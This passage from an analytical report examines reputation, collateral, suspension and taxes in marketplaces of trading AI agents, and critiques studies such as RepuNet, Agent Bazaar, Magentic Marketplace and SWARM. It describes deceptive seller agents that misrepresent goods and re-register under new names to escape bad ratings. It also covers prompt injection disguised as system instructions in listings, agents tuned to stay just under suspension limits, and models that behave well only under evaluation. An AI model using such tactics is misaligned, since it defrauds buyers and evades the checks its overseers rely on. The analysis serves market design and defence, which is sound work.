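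Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints. Another study they cite found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. An AI agent could read a seller's whole record before every purchase, so it should be less likely to overlook complaints. eBay also did not rely on reputation alone, since it pursued outright fraud and later added buyer protection.

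### Experiments with AI agents

The best evidence for natural reputation among agents comes from *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a system called RepuNet and tested it on groups of 20 agents in three games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the second, agents decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme that helped everyone. In the third, one agent invested money with another, which had promised to share the proceeds but could break that promise.

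After each meeting, an agent with RepuNet wrote a short description of its partner, scored the partner from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a contact. The agent could also gossip about the partner to another agent. No platform computed a score or punished anyone. The table shows the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs of each version.

| Game | Reputation and gossip | Reputation only | Gossip only | Neither |
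|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 93% | 90% | 46% | 9% |
| Energy saving | 85% | 81% | 29% | 19% |
| Investment | 98% | 96% | 26% | 17% |

Agents' own records of their partners accounted for most of the benefit, and gossip added only two to four percentage points. This is encouraging for small markets where the same agents keep meeting, but less so for a market with thousands of sellers, where a buyer's own records would cover very few of them and it would have to rely on what others said. The gossip in the energy game may not have been much use as a warning, since about 90% of it was positive.

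The agents also started out unusually friendly. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ren and colleagues told ten of the 20 to be altruistic and cooperative, and the other ten to put their own gains first. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among entirely self-interested agents, calls this reliance on altruists a limitation. Altruism can't explain the whole result, though. Without reputation, cooperation fell to 9%, so most of the altruists must have stopped cooperating too. But Ren and colleagues didn't plant determined saboteurs, whereas Ng and Shen did in their communication-only market, and no agent could come back under a new name.

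Most of the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models, and reputation raised cooperation to 95% with both. RepuNet also adds overhead, because each meeting leads to several extra model calls to judge the partner and decide how to respond.

*Sponsored Discovery Mechanism for the Web of Open Agents* (Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis, 2026), an undergraduate project at the University of Campinas in Brazil, tested engineered reputation instead. A platform chose one of five competing agents to answer each exam question. Under the simplest rule, it chose the agent with the highest advertising bid. A second rule also counted whether the question fell within an agent's declared subjects. A third added a reputation score based mainly on recent accuracy, with some credit for speed and low cost.

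When every agent was honest, the platform got 44.8% of answers right without reputation scores and 44.7% with them. The researchers then replaced one agent with a fraudster that claimed to know every subject and answered at random. The share of correct answers fell to 35.0% without reputation scores and 41.2% with them, so the scores prevented much of the damage but not all.

Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis conclude that reputation is enough in a benign market but not when agents misreport their expertise. They base this on the effect of adding a stricter rule to reputation, one that heavily marks down any agent working outside its declared subjects. The rule raised the share of correct answers by 2.2 percentage points (±1.0) with a fraudster present and by 1.5 points (±0.6) when every agent was honest. These gains are too close to show that reputation is enough in one market but not the other.

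The experiment's conditions also favored reputation, because the platform checked every answer against a key, which a marketplace for code audits does not have. Even with the key, the fraudster kept winning work for roughly 25 of the 200 rounds before its score collapsed. Lacerda Benevides and Dos Reis acknowledge that it could then have started over by registering again.

### What reputation needs

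Shunning works only on a seller that has to keep its name. If the seller in the first example could return under a new name and charge the same price, it would make $6 on every trade by cheating and $4 by honest work, however patient it was. Buyers can protect themselves by paying newcomers less, but this also lowers what honest newcomers earn. The problem is particularly relevant to AI agents because they can easily get new names.

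The seller must also expect future trades to be worth more than it could gain by cheating on the current one. A seller can build a perfect record on $1 jobs and then steal $10,000 on the first large one. The buyer would get no warning from a single score that counts all jobs equally.

For reputation to be enough, buyers have to be able to judge quality after they buy. If they discover faults late, a seller can profit from cheating many times before anyone avoids it. If buyers discover faults in the $6 trades only after ten sales, *δ* has to be at least 0.90 to keep the seller honest, and after 100 sales it has to be at least 0.99. Buyers can judge a meal or a data lookup at once, but a hidden flaw in code may not appear for months.

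Reputation is enough on its own only if victims report fraud and the reports are honest. If only half of the frauds in the example become known, the minimum *δ* rises from one third to one half, and if only one in ten does, it rises to 0.83. False complaints hurt honest sellers. With a *δ* of 0.95, a lifetime of honest $4 trades is worth $80. If each trade carries a 10% chance of a false accusation that ends the seller's career, those trades are worth less than $28.

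Finally, reputation is enough only if each loss is small, because buyers learn that a seller is dishonest only after someone has been cheated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new sellers are dishonest and each cheats one buyer before the others find out. If each loss is $10, buyers lose $500 in total, so even a perfect check of every seller in advance would be worth only 50 cents per seller. At $50,000 per loss, the same check would be worth $2,500 per seller.

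## Why does reputation fail when the traders are AI agents?

Reputation keeps a seller honest only if a bad record stays with the seller and drives buyers away. Both conditions can fail with AI agents, because an owner can replace an agent's name, or the software behind the name, in seconds, and buying agents don't always act on the records they see.

### Free names and the cost of starting over

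In the earlier example, a seller earns $4 from an honest trade and $6 from cheating, so cheating always pays when new names are free. If a new name costs $1, the seller still makes $5 per trade by cheating. Cheating stops paying only when starting over under a new name costs more than the extra $2 it earns. If cheating earned $400 instead of $6, starting over would have to cost more than $396.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free names affect a whole market. Players meet in random pairs. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. After each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new players arrive. Players can see the full history of every name but can't tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

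If players have to keep their names, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with veterans who followed the rule in the last round, and cheats any veteran who broke it. As long as no more than half the players leave each round, nobody gains by breaking the rule. The rule stops working when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat for a payoff of 2, take a new name, and cheat again when others cooperate with the apparent newcomer.

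In theory, cheating could be deterred by a harsher rule under which everyone stops cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. Friedman and Resnick consider this far too fragile, since one vandal or one mistyped key would destroy the market.

The remaining safeguard is distrust of newcomers, who have to "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment for a while. Suppose a newcomer cooperates in its first round while a veteran cheats it, and is treated as a veteran from then on. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains an extra 1 now but has to start again as a newcomer, losing 1 in the next round instead of gaining 1. That leaves it 2 worse off in that round, so cheating brings no expected gain if the player has at least an even chance of staying for another round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one in a large market with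 even a small share of malicious players or honest mistakes.

When a veteran cheats an honest newcomer, the newcomer loses out and the pair gains 1 in total instead of 2. If one player in ten is new each round, about 18% of meetings pair a newcomer with a veteran, and the market loses about 9% of its possible gains. If half the players are new, it loses 25%. Agent markets could easily have many newcomers, because an owner can create an agent for a single task.

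In the $4 and $6 example, buyers could charge dues by paying each new seller slightly over $2 less for its first job. That would be a tiny share of income for a seller that goes on to make 100 sales, but about half the income of an agent that exists for one job. The dues also have to match the most a cheat could gain. In a market where cheating brings in $400, an honest newcomer would have to give up the profit from 99 ordinary trades before anyone trusted it.

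Suspicion can also put people off. Friedman and Resnick describe an online support group for parents of premature babies where an impostor had posted for months. Members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were such parents, and the suspicious atmosphere put off some newcomers.

An entry fee could replace dues. It transfers money instead of wasting it, and buyers can then trust newcomers, but it keeps out anyone who expects to gain less than the fee. Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person one pseudonym per community. The pseudonym hides the person's identity, but a cheat can't get another one. In their model, this restores as much cooperation as real names would. One owner can run thousands of AI agents, so the issuer would have to limit certificates per owner. Somebody would also have to check who the owners are, so the scheme doesn't rely on reputation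 alone.

### When a good record becomes a temptation

Even when starting over is expensive, a good reputation can make cheating more attractive, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a better record, which gives it more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically.

An agent's record in the model has two parts, each between 0 and 1. The score measures how good its ratings are, and maturity measures how much evidence supports them. Together they determine how much business the agent handles. In the numerical examples, business is proportional to the square root of score times maturity, so an agent with a perfect score but almost no history gets little business.

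In each period, an honest agent earns a fee on its business and decides how much to spend on doing good work. An agent that cheats takes a large share of the money it holds, pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor record. The deviation region is the set of scores and maturities at which cheating is worth more than honesty.

The baseline figures in Gatta and colleagues show how this works, if we set the most business an agent can attract at $1,000 a period. The honest fee is 6%, a cheat can take 70%, re-entry costs $50, and a new name attracts $10 of business. The discount factor is 0.9, so a dollar every period is worth $10 in total. Records change so slowly that one period barely affects them.

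An agent with $500 of business earns $30 a period if it is honest, which is worth $300. If it cheats, it takes $350, pays $50 to return under a new name, and then earns about $5 in total, so cheating is worth $305. The table compares honesty and cheating with and without required collateral equal to 10% of the agent's business. The agent forfeits the collateral if it cheats, and locking it up costs 3% of its value per period.

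| Business per period | Honest, no collateral | Cheating, no collateral | Honest, 10% collateral | Cheating, 10% collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $240 | $235 | $228 | $195 |
| $500 | $300 | $305 | $285 | $255 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $570 | $555 |

Without collateral, the agents with the best records are the ones that cheat. Collateral of 10% makes honesty the better choice for all of them. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and found that more collateral generally shrank the range of conditions under which agents cheat.

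The result depends heavily on how patient the agents are. At a discount factor of 0.95, the 6% fee is worth $1.20 for each dollar of business, well above the 70 cents a cheat could take, so none of the agents in the table would cheat even without collateral. This helps the case for light governance, because agents that trade frequently should have high discount factors. But the example makes honesty look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out the cost of doing good work and assumes that a cheat almost never regains its old business. If new names could build records quickly, cheating would be more attractive.

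In the model, forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deters cheating more than letting it keep its old name with a lower score. The old name's long history continues to attract customers, as it did for the established eBay seller in the previous section. Permanent names are therefore not enough if a cheat can keep most of its standing.

Even when nobody cheats, collateral lowers the value of honest work at the top, from $600 to $570 in the table. It also weakens the incentive to do good work, because the extra business that a better score attracts is less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest amount of collateral that deters cheating.

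Gatta and colleagues also warn that excessive collateral could backfire. Suppose an agent had to lock up collateral equal to 65% of its business, at a cost of 10% per period. For each dollar of business, it would spend 6.5 cents to earn a 6-cent fee, so honest work would lose money, while a cheat could still keep 5 cents before paying to re-enter. They suggest the deviation region might then grow, but leave this case for future work. Under the assumptions they do analyse, in which honest work stays profitable and records barely change, more collateral never enlarges the region.

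The model also assumes that a cheat always forfeits its collateral. In a market for code audits, somebody would first have to prove the audit was dishonest. If the platform could prove only half of all cases, a cheat that posted 10% collateral would lose 5% on average. Cheating would then be worth $605 to the largest agent in the table, compared with $570 for honesty.

### A name without a fixed agent behind it

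Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that a permanent name would not solve the problem, because a language-model agent may have no stable self for a record to describe. An agent combines a model, a prompt, tools and stored memory, and its operator can change any of these without changing the name. The operator could also hand the account to somebody else.

Suppose an agent earns 500 good ratings for code audits using an expensive model, and its owner switches to a cheap one. The agent keeps its ratings even though its audits get worse. Hu and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, the registry standard described earlier, allows this because it ties an agent's identity to a blockchain address, not to the software behind it.

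An agent's behaviour can also change when its owner does nothing. The company that supplies the model may update it without notice. An attacker can plant false memories in a reputable agent, or hijack it through instructions hidden in a document it reads. A model can also behave well under evaluation and differently elsewhere. In each case, the agent's record is a poor guide to how it will behave in the next trade.

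AI agents are also hard to punish. A language model's weights don't change during ordinary use, so it learns nothing from a bad rating unless someone stores the lesson, which the operator can then delete. Operators can also replace a banned agent with an identical copy. An agent may need only a few hours to build up a good record on tiny jobs before committing one large theft.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs to work, including a lasting and costly identity, consistent behaviour, memory, and a trader that suffers when its reputation falls. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to language-model agents and that platforms should constrain and monitor agents in advance.

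That conclusion is too strong. The paper is a conceptual argument that draws on other people's experiments, and it puts too much weight on whether the agent itself can suffer. The $4 seller doesn't need to feel anything for reputation to work, because its owner chooses the software and loses money when customers leave. Similarly, a restaurant's reputation survives a change of cook because the owner still wants customers to come back.

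The paper also overstates an earlier result. It says Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation collapses when traders can freely change names, but they found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. Hu and colleagues have better support for their point that the agents in the RepuNet experiments kept the same configurations throughout.

Hu and colleagues' point about hidden changes to the software still holds. As one remedy, they suggest tying each record to an exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. This could be very expensive. An honest seller that fixed a bug would have to earn its reputation again as a newcomer. A looser rule that ignored small changes would avoid this, but a single sentence added to a prompt can change how an agent behaves.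 They acknowledge that nobody has settled how fine-grained the rule should be.

### Holding the operator or a deposit responsible

The best reply to Hu and colleagues is that the track record can be attached to the operator instead of the agent. A firm that switched to a cheaper model would then damage its own reputation, which would hurt the sales of every other agent it runs. Replacing the agent would not help, because the new one would inherit the firm's record.

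Hu and colleagues accept that operator reputation works for today's services with identifiable operators. They expect it to work less well as agents hire other agents, because the person who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened. Some agents may eventually have no responsible owner at all. These concerns about the future are reasonable, but they don't show that operator reputation fails in a marketplace where a known firm funds each agent.

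Judging agents by their operators' records requires someone to verify the operators, and an open registry has no one to do it. A dishonest firm can also close and reopen as a new company, though this takes more time and money than creating a blockchain address. Even a verified operator's record may be too broad to be useful. A firm might run an excellent translation agent and an unreliable code-auditing agent, and a buyer of audits needs to know about the auditing agent.

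A deposit works even if nobody knows who the operator is. A deposit of just over $2 would stop the $6 cheat if the platform could prove every fraud, but it would have to exceed $20 if the platform could prove only one in ten. An honest seller eventually gets the money back, so a deposit is less costly than dues or an entry fee of the same size. At 10% interest, a $20 deposit costs the seller $2 a year.

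Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make it unprofitable to create masses of fake identities, but object that this replaces reputation with economic regulation. It does, but the regulation can be very light for small trades. It may not be for large ones, since Ruan and Zhang estimated a $376,000 deposit for a high-risk task. Buyers would also still need ratings, because they can't tell from a deposit which of two honest sellers does better work.

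### Buyers who overlook the ratings

A lasting record deters cheating only if buyers use it. In the $4 and $6 example, every buyer avoided a known cheat. Suppose instead that only a share *x* of buyers check the record, and a seller with a bad one can go on cheating the rest. The seller then stays honest only if

*δx* ≥ 1/3

where *δ* is the discount factor. If half of all buyers check, *δ* has to be at least two thirds. If fewer than a third of them check, cheating pays no matter how patient the seller is.

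*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether AI buyers use ratings in a simulated used-car market. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers traded for 50 rounds. Sellers knew each car's true quality, while buyers saw up to five listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's rating. Each round, a buyer could buy one car or pass. After buying, they could vote the seller up or down. A seller's rating was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes.

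One deceiver controlled 0, 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. It advertised poor cars as better ones and wrote each seller's listings in a different style so that the sellers would look unrelated. If a seller's rating fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new one that started at 0.8.

When the deceiver controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5% of revenue. When it controlled nine, it took between 10% and 17%, depending on whether the buyers were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. Gemini bought the fewest fraudulent cars. These shares of revenue are much lower than the deceiver's share of sellers, so the buyers were largely able to avoid it.

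But a few bad purchases can cause large losses. A buyer who pays $45,000 for a poor car worth $5,000 loses $40,000. A perfect car is worth $50,000 and normally sells for at least $42,500, so a buyer gains at most $7,500 from one and would need more than five such purchases to make up for a single fraud. When the deceiver ran six sellers, ordinary Gemini buyers had large losses overall.

Trade also fell as the number of dishonest sellers rose, from about ten bids per round with three dishonest sellers to six bids with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute the decline to buyers skipping suspicious listings, a pattern that resembles Akerlof's market for lemons. Some of the decline may also have occurred because only three honest sellers were left.

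The ratings distinguished honest sellers, who kept nearly perfect scores, from the deceiver, whose scores fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary buyers did not use this difference systematically. It is less clear how much new names helped the deceiver, because its typical rating was above the level at which it replaced a seller, and Karten and colleagues do not report how many replacements it made. The market also hid sellers' names, so buyers couldn't use their own past dealings to avoid a particular seller. The experiment therefore tests published scores and provides little evidence about how reputation works without them.

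The buyer did better when instructed to be more sceptical by comparing each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, checking whether the seller's rating fitted the description and looking for patterns across listings. It also reviewed its own past decisions. With six dishonest sellers and Gemini as the buyer, this cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30% with little effect on the amount of trade. Buyers' large losses fell almost to zero. Each setting had only three runs, and some of the improvement probably came from checking prices rather than ratings. Still, the change required only better instructions and some extra computation, without audits, deposits or suspensions.

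### Fast offers and false credentials

AI buyers may also pay too little attention to quality in general. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price, and could exchange messages with the businesses' agents before paying.

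All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. This market had no ratings, but the same habit would undermine ratings in a market that used them. If buyers accept the first offer, sellers gain more by answering quickly than by building a good record, and a fast seller with a bad record can still win work.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer lists, and an excellent reputation doesn't help a seller that buyers never contact.

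Bansal and colleagues also tested ways for a business to manipulate buyers through its own description. Some descriptions included fake awards or false claims of thousands of satisfied customers, while others included warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attacks were text disguised as system instructions, such as an order to choose the restaurant regardless of anything else. The researchers report vulnerabilities across the models they tested. False awards and reviews particularly undermine reputation because a dishonest newcomer can claim a record it never earned. A marketplace can reduce this risk by showing verified ratings separately from the seller's own text, but it must also keep out fake feedback, which already appears in live registries.

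These results come from older models. The proprietary ones were GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (all 2025). The smaller open models included GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-14b. When the search was easy, with the three best matches supplied for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but the buyers in *Agent Bazaar* were newer and still made poor use of ratings.

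A marketplace could deal with the bias towards fast offers, without waiting for better models, by collecting offers for a few seconds and showing them together in random order. Buyers might still favour whichever offer they read first, but sellers could no longer win that position by answering quickly. Every trade would take slightly longer, which matters little for a buyer hiring a contractor but could be significant for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases an hour.

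## Why did strict governance lower welfare without lowering harm in one simulation?

The weaknesses of reputation give a marketplace a reason to add safeguards, but Aiersilan and Savitt concluded from the simulation mentioned earlier that safeguards can greatly reduce welfare without stopping bad trades. Welfare was 40% lower under strict governance, and the average risk of harm per trade was no lower. Much of this result comes from how they built the simulation. Its agents were scripted, so penalties could not change their behaviour, and the welfare figures appear to leave out harm to outsiders and to treat taxes as money destroyed. Counting harm to outsiders would probably reverse the conclusion about suspension, the one safeguard that clearly made trades safer.

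### How the simulation scores a trade

The simulation runs on SWARM, open-source software that Savitt released in 2026. Instead of labelling each trade good or bad, the software estimates the probability *p* that the trade was beneficial. It uses four signals: progress on the task, how often the agent had to redo work, how often a checker rejected the work, and engagement. Progress has a weight of 0.4 and the other signals 0.2 each. Together they give a score *v* between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a probability:

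*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*v*))

A score of 0 gives a *p* of 0.5, the best possible score gives 0.88 and the worst gives 0.12.

If a good trade gains the two traders *g* and a bad one loses them *b*, their expected surplus is

*S* = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*

A bad trade also harms outsiders by *h*, so the expected harm to them is (1 − *p*)*h*. In the ungoverned market, *g* is 2, *b* is 1 and *h* is 2. A trade with a *p* of 0.7 therefore has an expected gain of 1.1 for the traders combined and an expected harm of 0.6 to outsiders.

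The traders split the surplus equally, and each one's payoff is

*S*/2 − *C* − *ρ*(1 − *p*)*h* + *wr*

*C* is the trader's governance charges, such as taxes and audit penalties. *ρ* is the fraction of the outside harm that each trader pays for. The last term is a reputation bonus, where *r* is the trader's reputation and *w* is the weight given to it. One trader may also pay the other, but this doesn't change their combined total.

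Aiersilan and Savitt measure harm by "toxicity", the average of 1 − *p* over the trades that agents accept. If every accepted trade has a *p* of 0.7, toxicity is 0.3. Because toxicity is an average, a safeguard that halves the number of trades of every kind halves total harm but leaves toxicity unchanged.

Each agent follows a script that determines the signals it produces. Honest agents make steady progress, while opportunists make less and are more erratic. Deceptive agents make almost no progress but keep their other signals high, and adversarial agents try to do as much damage as possible. Some scenarios add cautious agents, which trade only with partners with clean records, or adversaries that behave well for a while after a suspension. Each scenario lasts 20 periods of 15 steps, and Aiersilan and Savitt ran each one five times with different random seeds.

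An agent that deceives successfully can look safe on this measure. If each signal runs from −1 to 1, an agent that makes no progress but gets the top value on the other three signals has a score of 0.6 and a *p* of 0.77, above the honest agents' average of 0.742. Toxicity could therefore miss some of the fraud that a safeguard is supposed to stop. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that nobody has calibrated *p* against human judgements of real trades.

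### Two markets with different agents

The headline result compares these two markets.

| | Ungoverned | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic agents | 1 | 2 |
| Deceptive agents | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial agents | 0 | 1 |
| Tax | None | 10% |
| Audit probability | None | 25% |
| Toxicity limit before suspension | None | 0.35 |
| Reputation kept each period | 100% | 85% |
| Traders' gain from a good trade | 2.0 | 2.5 |
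| Traders' loss from a bad trade | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Outside harm from a bad trade | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 |

Aiersilan and Savitt attribute the whole welfare gap of 72.88 to governance, but the strict market also has two extra agents, one opportunistic and one adversarial. These agents should have raised its toxicity. Its toxicity was the same, which suggests that the safeguards prevented some harm.

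The stakes differ too, so at a *p* of 0.7, an average trade gains the traders 1.1 in the ungoverned market and 1.3 in the strict one, before any charges. This difference favours the strict market, so it can't explain the lower welfare there. But it means a unit of welfare represents a different amount of trade in each market.

A fair test would keep the strict market's seven agents and payoffs but turn off all the safeguards. Aiersilan and Savitt's tests of single safeguards come close, because each one starts with the strict market and changes one setting.

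### One safeguard at a time

Each row below relaxes one safeguard and leaves the others at their strict settings.

| Strict market with | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| No tax | 0.294 | 136.2 |
| No audits | 0.299 | 111.9 |
| Suspension limit raised to 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |
| No loss of reputation over time | 0.292 | 117.7 |

The 10% tax lowered welfare by about 20% and did not reduce toxicity. A 30% tax lowered welfare by 47%, and toxicity rose to 0.313, an increase of about twice the typical spread between runs. Raising the audit probability from zero to 50% lowered welfare by about 5% and barely changed toxicity.

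Suspension was the only safeguard with a clear benefit. According to SWARM's project page, it freezes any agent whose recent toxicity exceeds a limit. Lowering the limit from 0.80 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by about 26%. The results for limits of 0.65 and 0.80 were identical to the last decimal place, which suggests that neither limit triggered a suspension. The 26% loss is therefore probably the difference between having suspensions and having none.

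Suspension lowered the market's toxicity by 0.027, or 8%. Toxicity could not have fallen anywhere near zero, because even honest agents, with an average *p* of 0.742, have an average toxicity of about 0.26. If every trade had been as safe as an honest agent's, toxicity would have fallen by about 0.07. This comparison is approximate because Aiersilan and Savitt may have used slightly different settings for the appendix table that gives the honest agents' average *p*. The same table gives adversarial agents an average *p* of 0.098, which is lower than the formula allows.

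When Aiersilan and Savitt lowered the limit to 0.20, the strictest they tested, welfare fell to 38.2 and toxicity rose to 0.335. A typical honest agent's toxicity is above 0.20, so the rule was probably suspending honest agents along with the bad ones. At 0.35, most honest agents could keep trading while the worst agents could not. A real platform would need good data on honest traders to find such a limit, and even a slight shift in scores could make the rule ruinous.

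Adding up the four changes in the table approximates the missing comparison. Without the tax, audits, suspensions and loss of reputation, the strict market's welfare would be about 187 and its toxicity about 0.312. By the study's own measure, the whole package therefore lowers welfare by about 42%, close to the 40% that Aiersilan and Savitt reported, and lowers toxicity by about 4%. These totals are only estimates, because the effect of one safeguard may depend on the others.

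### Agents that cannot respond to a penalty

The tax and the audits could not deter any agent. An opportunistic agent does the same careless work whether the tax is zero or 30%, because its scripted behavior doesn't depend on the tax. Suspension works differently because it stops an agent from trading whether or not the agent responds to penalties.

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge as a limitation that their agents treat taxes, audits and suspensions as "mere accounting penalties" and can't change strategy in response. In the break-even test described earlier, this means assuming that the share of dishonest trades stays the same however heavily the platform punishes cheats. The study can therefore measure what safeguards cost and how well suspension removes bad agents, but not whether penalties deter cheating.

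Some of the paper's explanations don't account for the agents being scripted. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that audits had little effect because deterrence had already reached its limit or the penalties were too weak, but a scripted agent would ignore a stronger penalty too. They also suggest that reducing reputations over time "demotivates" cooperative agents. A simpler explanation for the higher welfare without this rule is that payoffs include a reputation bonus, so when reputations last longer, payoffs rise even if the agents make exactly the same trades.

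The test of charges for outside harm shows how little the agents respond. Aiersilan and Savitt varied *ρ*, the fraction of the harm that each trader pays, from 0 to 1. Toxicity was 0.3150 at all six settings, with the same spread between runs, so the charges evidently had no effect on which trades took place. Welfare fell from 262 to −67 as *ρ* rose.

In a companion simulation, the agents could adjust how good a trade had to be before they accepted it. Compared with a fixed standard, this flexibility combined with charges for outside harm lowered toxicity by 34% and raised welfare by 137% at a *ρ* of 1. Agents that learned to improve their work after rejections also helped welfare recover. Aiersilan and Savitt conclude that welfare collapsed earlier because the agents couldn't adapt, and that charging for harm doesn't have to cause a collapse.

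The companion result supports charges that vary with risk, at least where traders can refuse bad deals, but it doesn't support the flat tax, which ignores risk. The 137% figure is also hard to interpret. If welfare started below zero, as it did in the main test when *ρ* was 1, a percentage increase is weak evidence that the market ended up better off than it would have been without the charges.

### What happened to the harm and the taxes

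A study of governance should count harm to outsiders once, no matter whose payoff it is subtracted from. The appendix gives a formula for each trader's payoff but none for welfare, and SWARM's documentation reports "total welfare" without defining it. If welfare is the sum of the two traders' payoffs, it omits this harm when *ρ* is 0, because neither payoff includes it, and counts it twice when *ρ* is 1, because the full harm is subtracted from each payoff.

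The published figures fit this definition. Toxicity in the *ρ* test was 0.315 and *h* was 2, so an average trade did 0.63 of outside harm. Raising *ρ* from 0 to 1 would then take twice that, 1.26, from each pair of traders. Welfare fell by about 330, which implies about 260 trades. At a *p* of 0.685, those trades would produce a surplus of about 276, close to the 262 that Aiersilan and Savitt reported before any charge for harm. Taxes and other charges could account for the difference. If welfare had counted the harm only once at a *ρ* of 1, the same fall would imply about 520 trades and a surplus of about 550, more than twice the reported figure.

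On this reading, the market's total gain never changed, because the same trades took place at every setting and did the same harm. When each trader pays for half the harm, it is counted exactly once, so the welfare figure at that setting is the correct one for every setting.

| Fraction each trader pays (*ρ*) | Reported welfare | Times outside harm counts | Welfare counting harm once |
|---|---|---|---|
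| 0 | 262 | 0 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 1 | 97 |
| 1 | −67 | 2 | 97 |

The reported fall from 262 to −67 would therefore come from bookkeeping. When *ρ* is 1, outsiders suffer about 165 in harm but the traders pay about 330, so somebody other than the traders has gained about 165. Adding that to −67 brings the total back to about 97.

Two traders who each pay half the cost of their harm together bear all of it, and the market's total gain is still positive. Aiersilan and Savitt's claim that welfare is below zero, and the market therefore unsustainable, when agents bear the full cost of their harm depends on charging for that harm twice. The double charge could damage a market where agents can refuse trades. With the payoffs in this test, a trade benefits society if *p* is above 0.6, but traders who each pay for all the harm would refuse any trade with *p* below 0.71. They would therefore refuse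 beneficial trades with *p* between 0.6 and 0.71.

SWARM's project page provides some support for this explanation. It reports that welfare was 55% higher in markets where only 20% of agents were honest than in markets where all of them were. It calls this "a measurement artifact of externality pricing" that disappears once *ρ* reaches 0.5. At that level, the two traders' payments cover all the harm, and the page describes a *ρ* of 0.5 or more as full pricing.

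### Suspension with outsiders included

The same problem probably affects the headline comparison and the tests of single safeguards. Aiersilan and Savitt mention charging agents for outside harm in only one scenario, the misalignment sweep. If *ρ* was 0 in the strict market, that market's welfare figures don't count any harm to outsiders that suspension prevented.

The table below estimates what that protection was worth by applying the strict market's payoffs to the toxicity that Aiersilan and Savitt reported at each suspension limit. In that market, a good trade gains the traders 2.5, while a bad one loses them 1.5 and harms outsiders by 3.

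| Average per trade | Limit of 0.80 | Limit of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Traders' gain | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Net gain | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Suspensions nearly doubled the average net gain per trade but reduced the number of trades. Dividing the reported welfare by the traders' gain per trade suggests that about 68 trades took place with suspensions for every 100 without them. Those 68 trades would produce a net gain of about 27, compared with about 21 for the 100. Total harm to outsiders would fall from 98 to 61, or about 38%, even though toxicity fell by only 8%.

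So suspension probably did society more good than harm. The estimate assumes that reputation bonuses were a small part of welfare and that taxes and audits took about the same share of the gains at both limits. The conclusion can survive some error, because suspensions would have to eliminate nearly half of all trades before society did better without them. The estimate also depends on *h*, which Aiersilan and Savitt chose. If bad trades did no harm to outsiders, suspension would only lower the traders' gains, as the reported figures suggest.

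Leaving out outside harm also makes the market with the highest welfare in the study look better than it was. Three of its eight agents were "threshold dancers", which try to behave just well enough to avoid suspension. Its welfare was 354.80, almost twice the ungoverned market's, but its toxicity was 0.353. At that toxicity, outside harm equals about three quarters of the traders' gain, compared with just over half in the ungoverned market. Counting that harm would eliminate most of the welfare difference between the two markets.

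Aiersilan and Savitt use this scenario to argue that a fixed limit encourages agents to operate just inside it. The scenario is poor evidence for this, because they describe the dancers as staying just below a toxicity of about 0.35, while the suspension limit was 0.80. The concern is still reasonable, since an agent in Ng and Shen's market could also cheat regularly without triggering a warning.

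### Taxes that nobody receives

The payoff formula subtracts taxes from both traders, but nobody receives the money. Aiersilan and Savitt call the tax "a pure deadweight loss", a term economists use for value that disappears. A real platform would receive the money and could use it to compensate victims or reduce its other fees.

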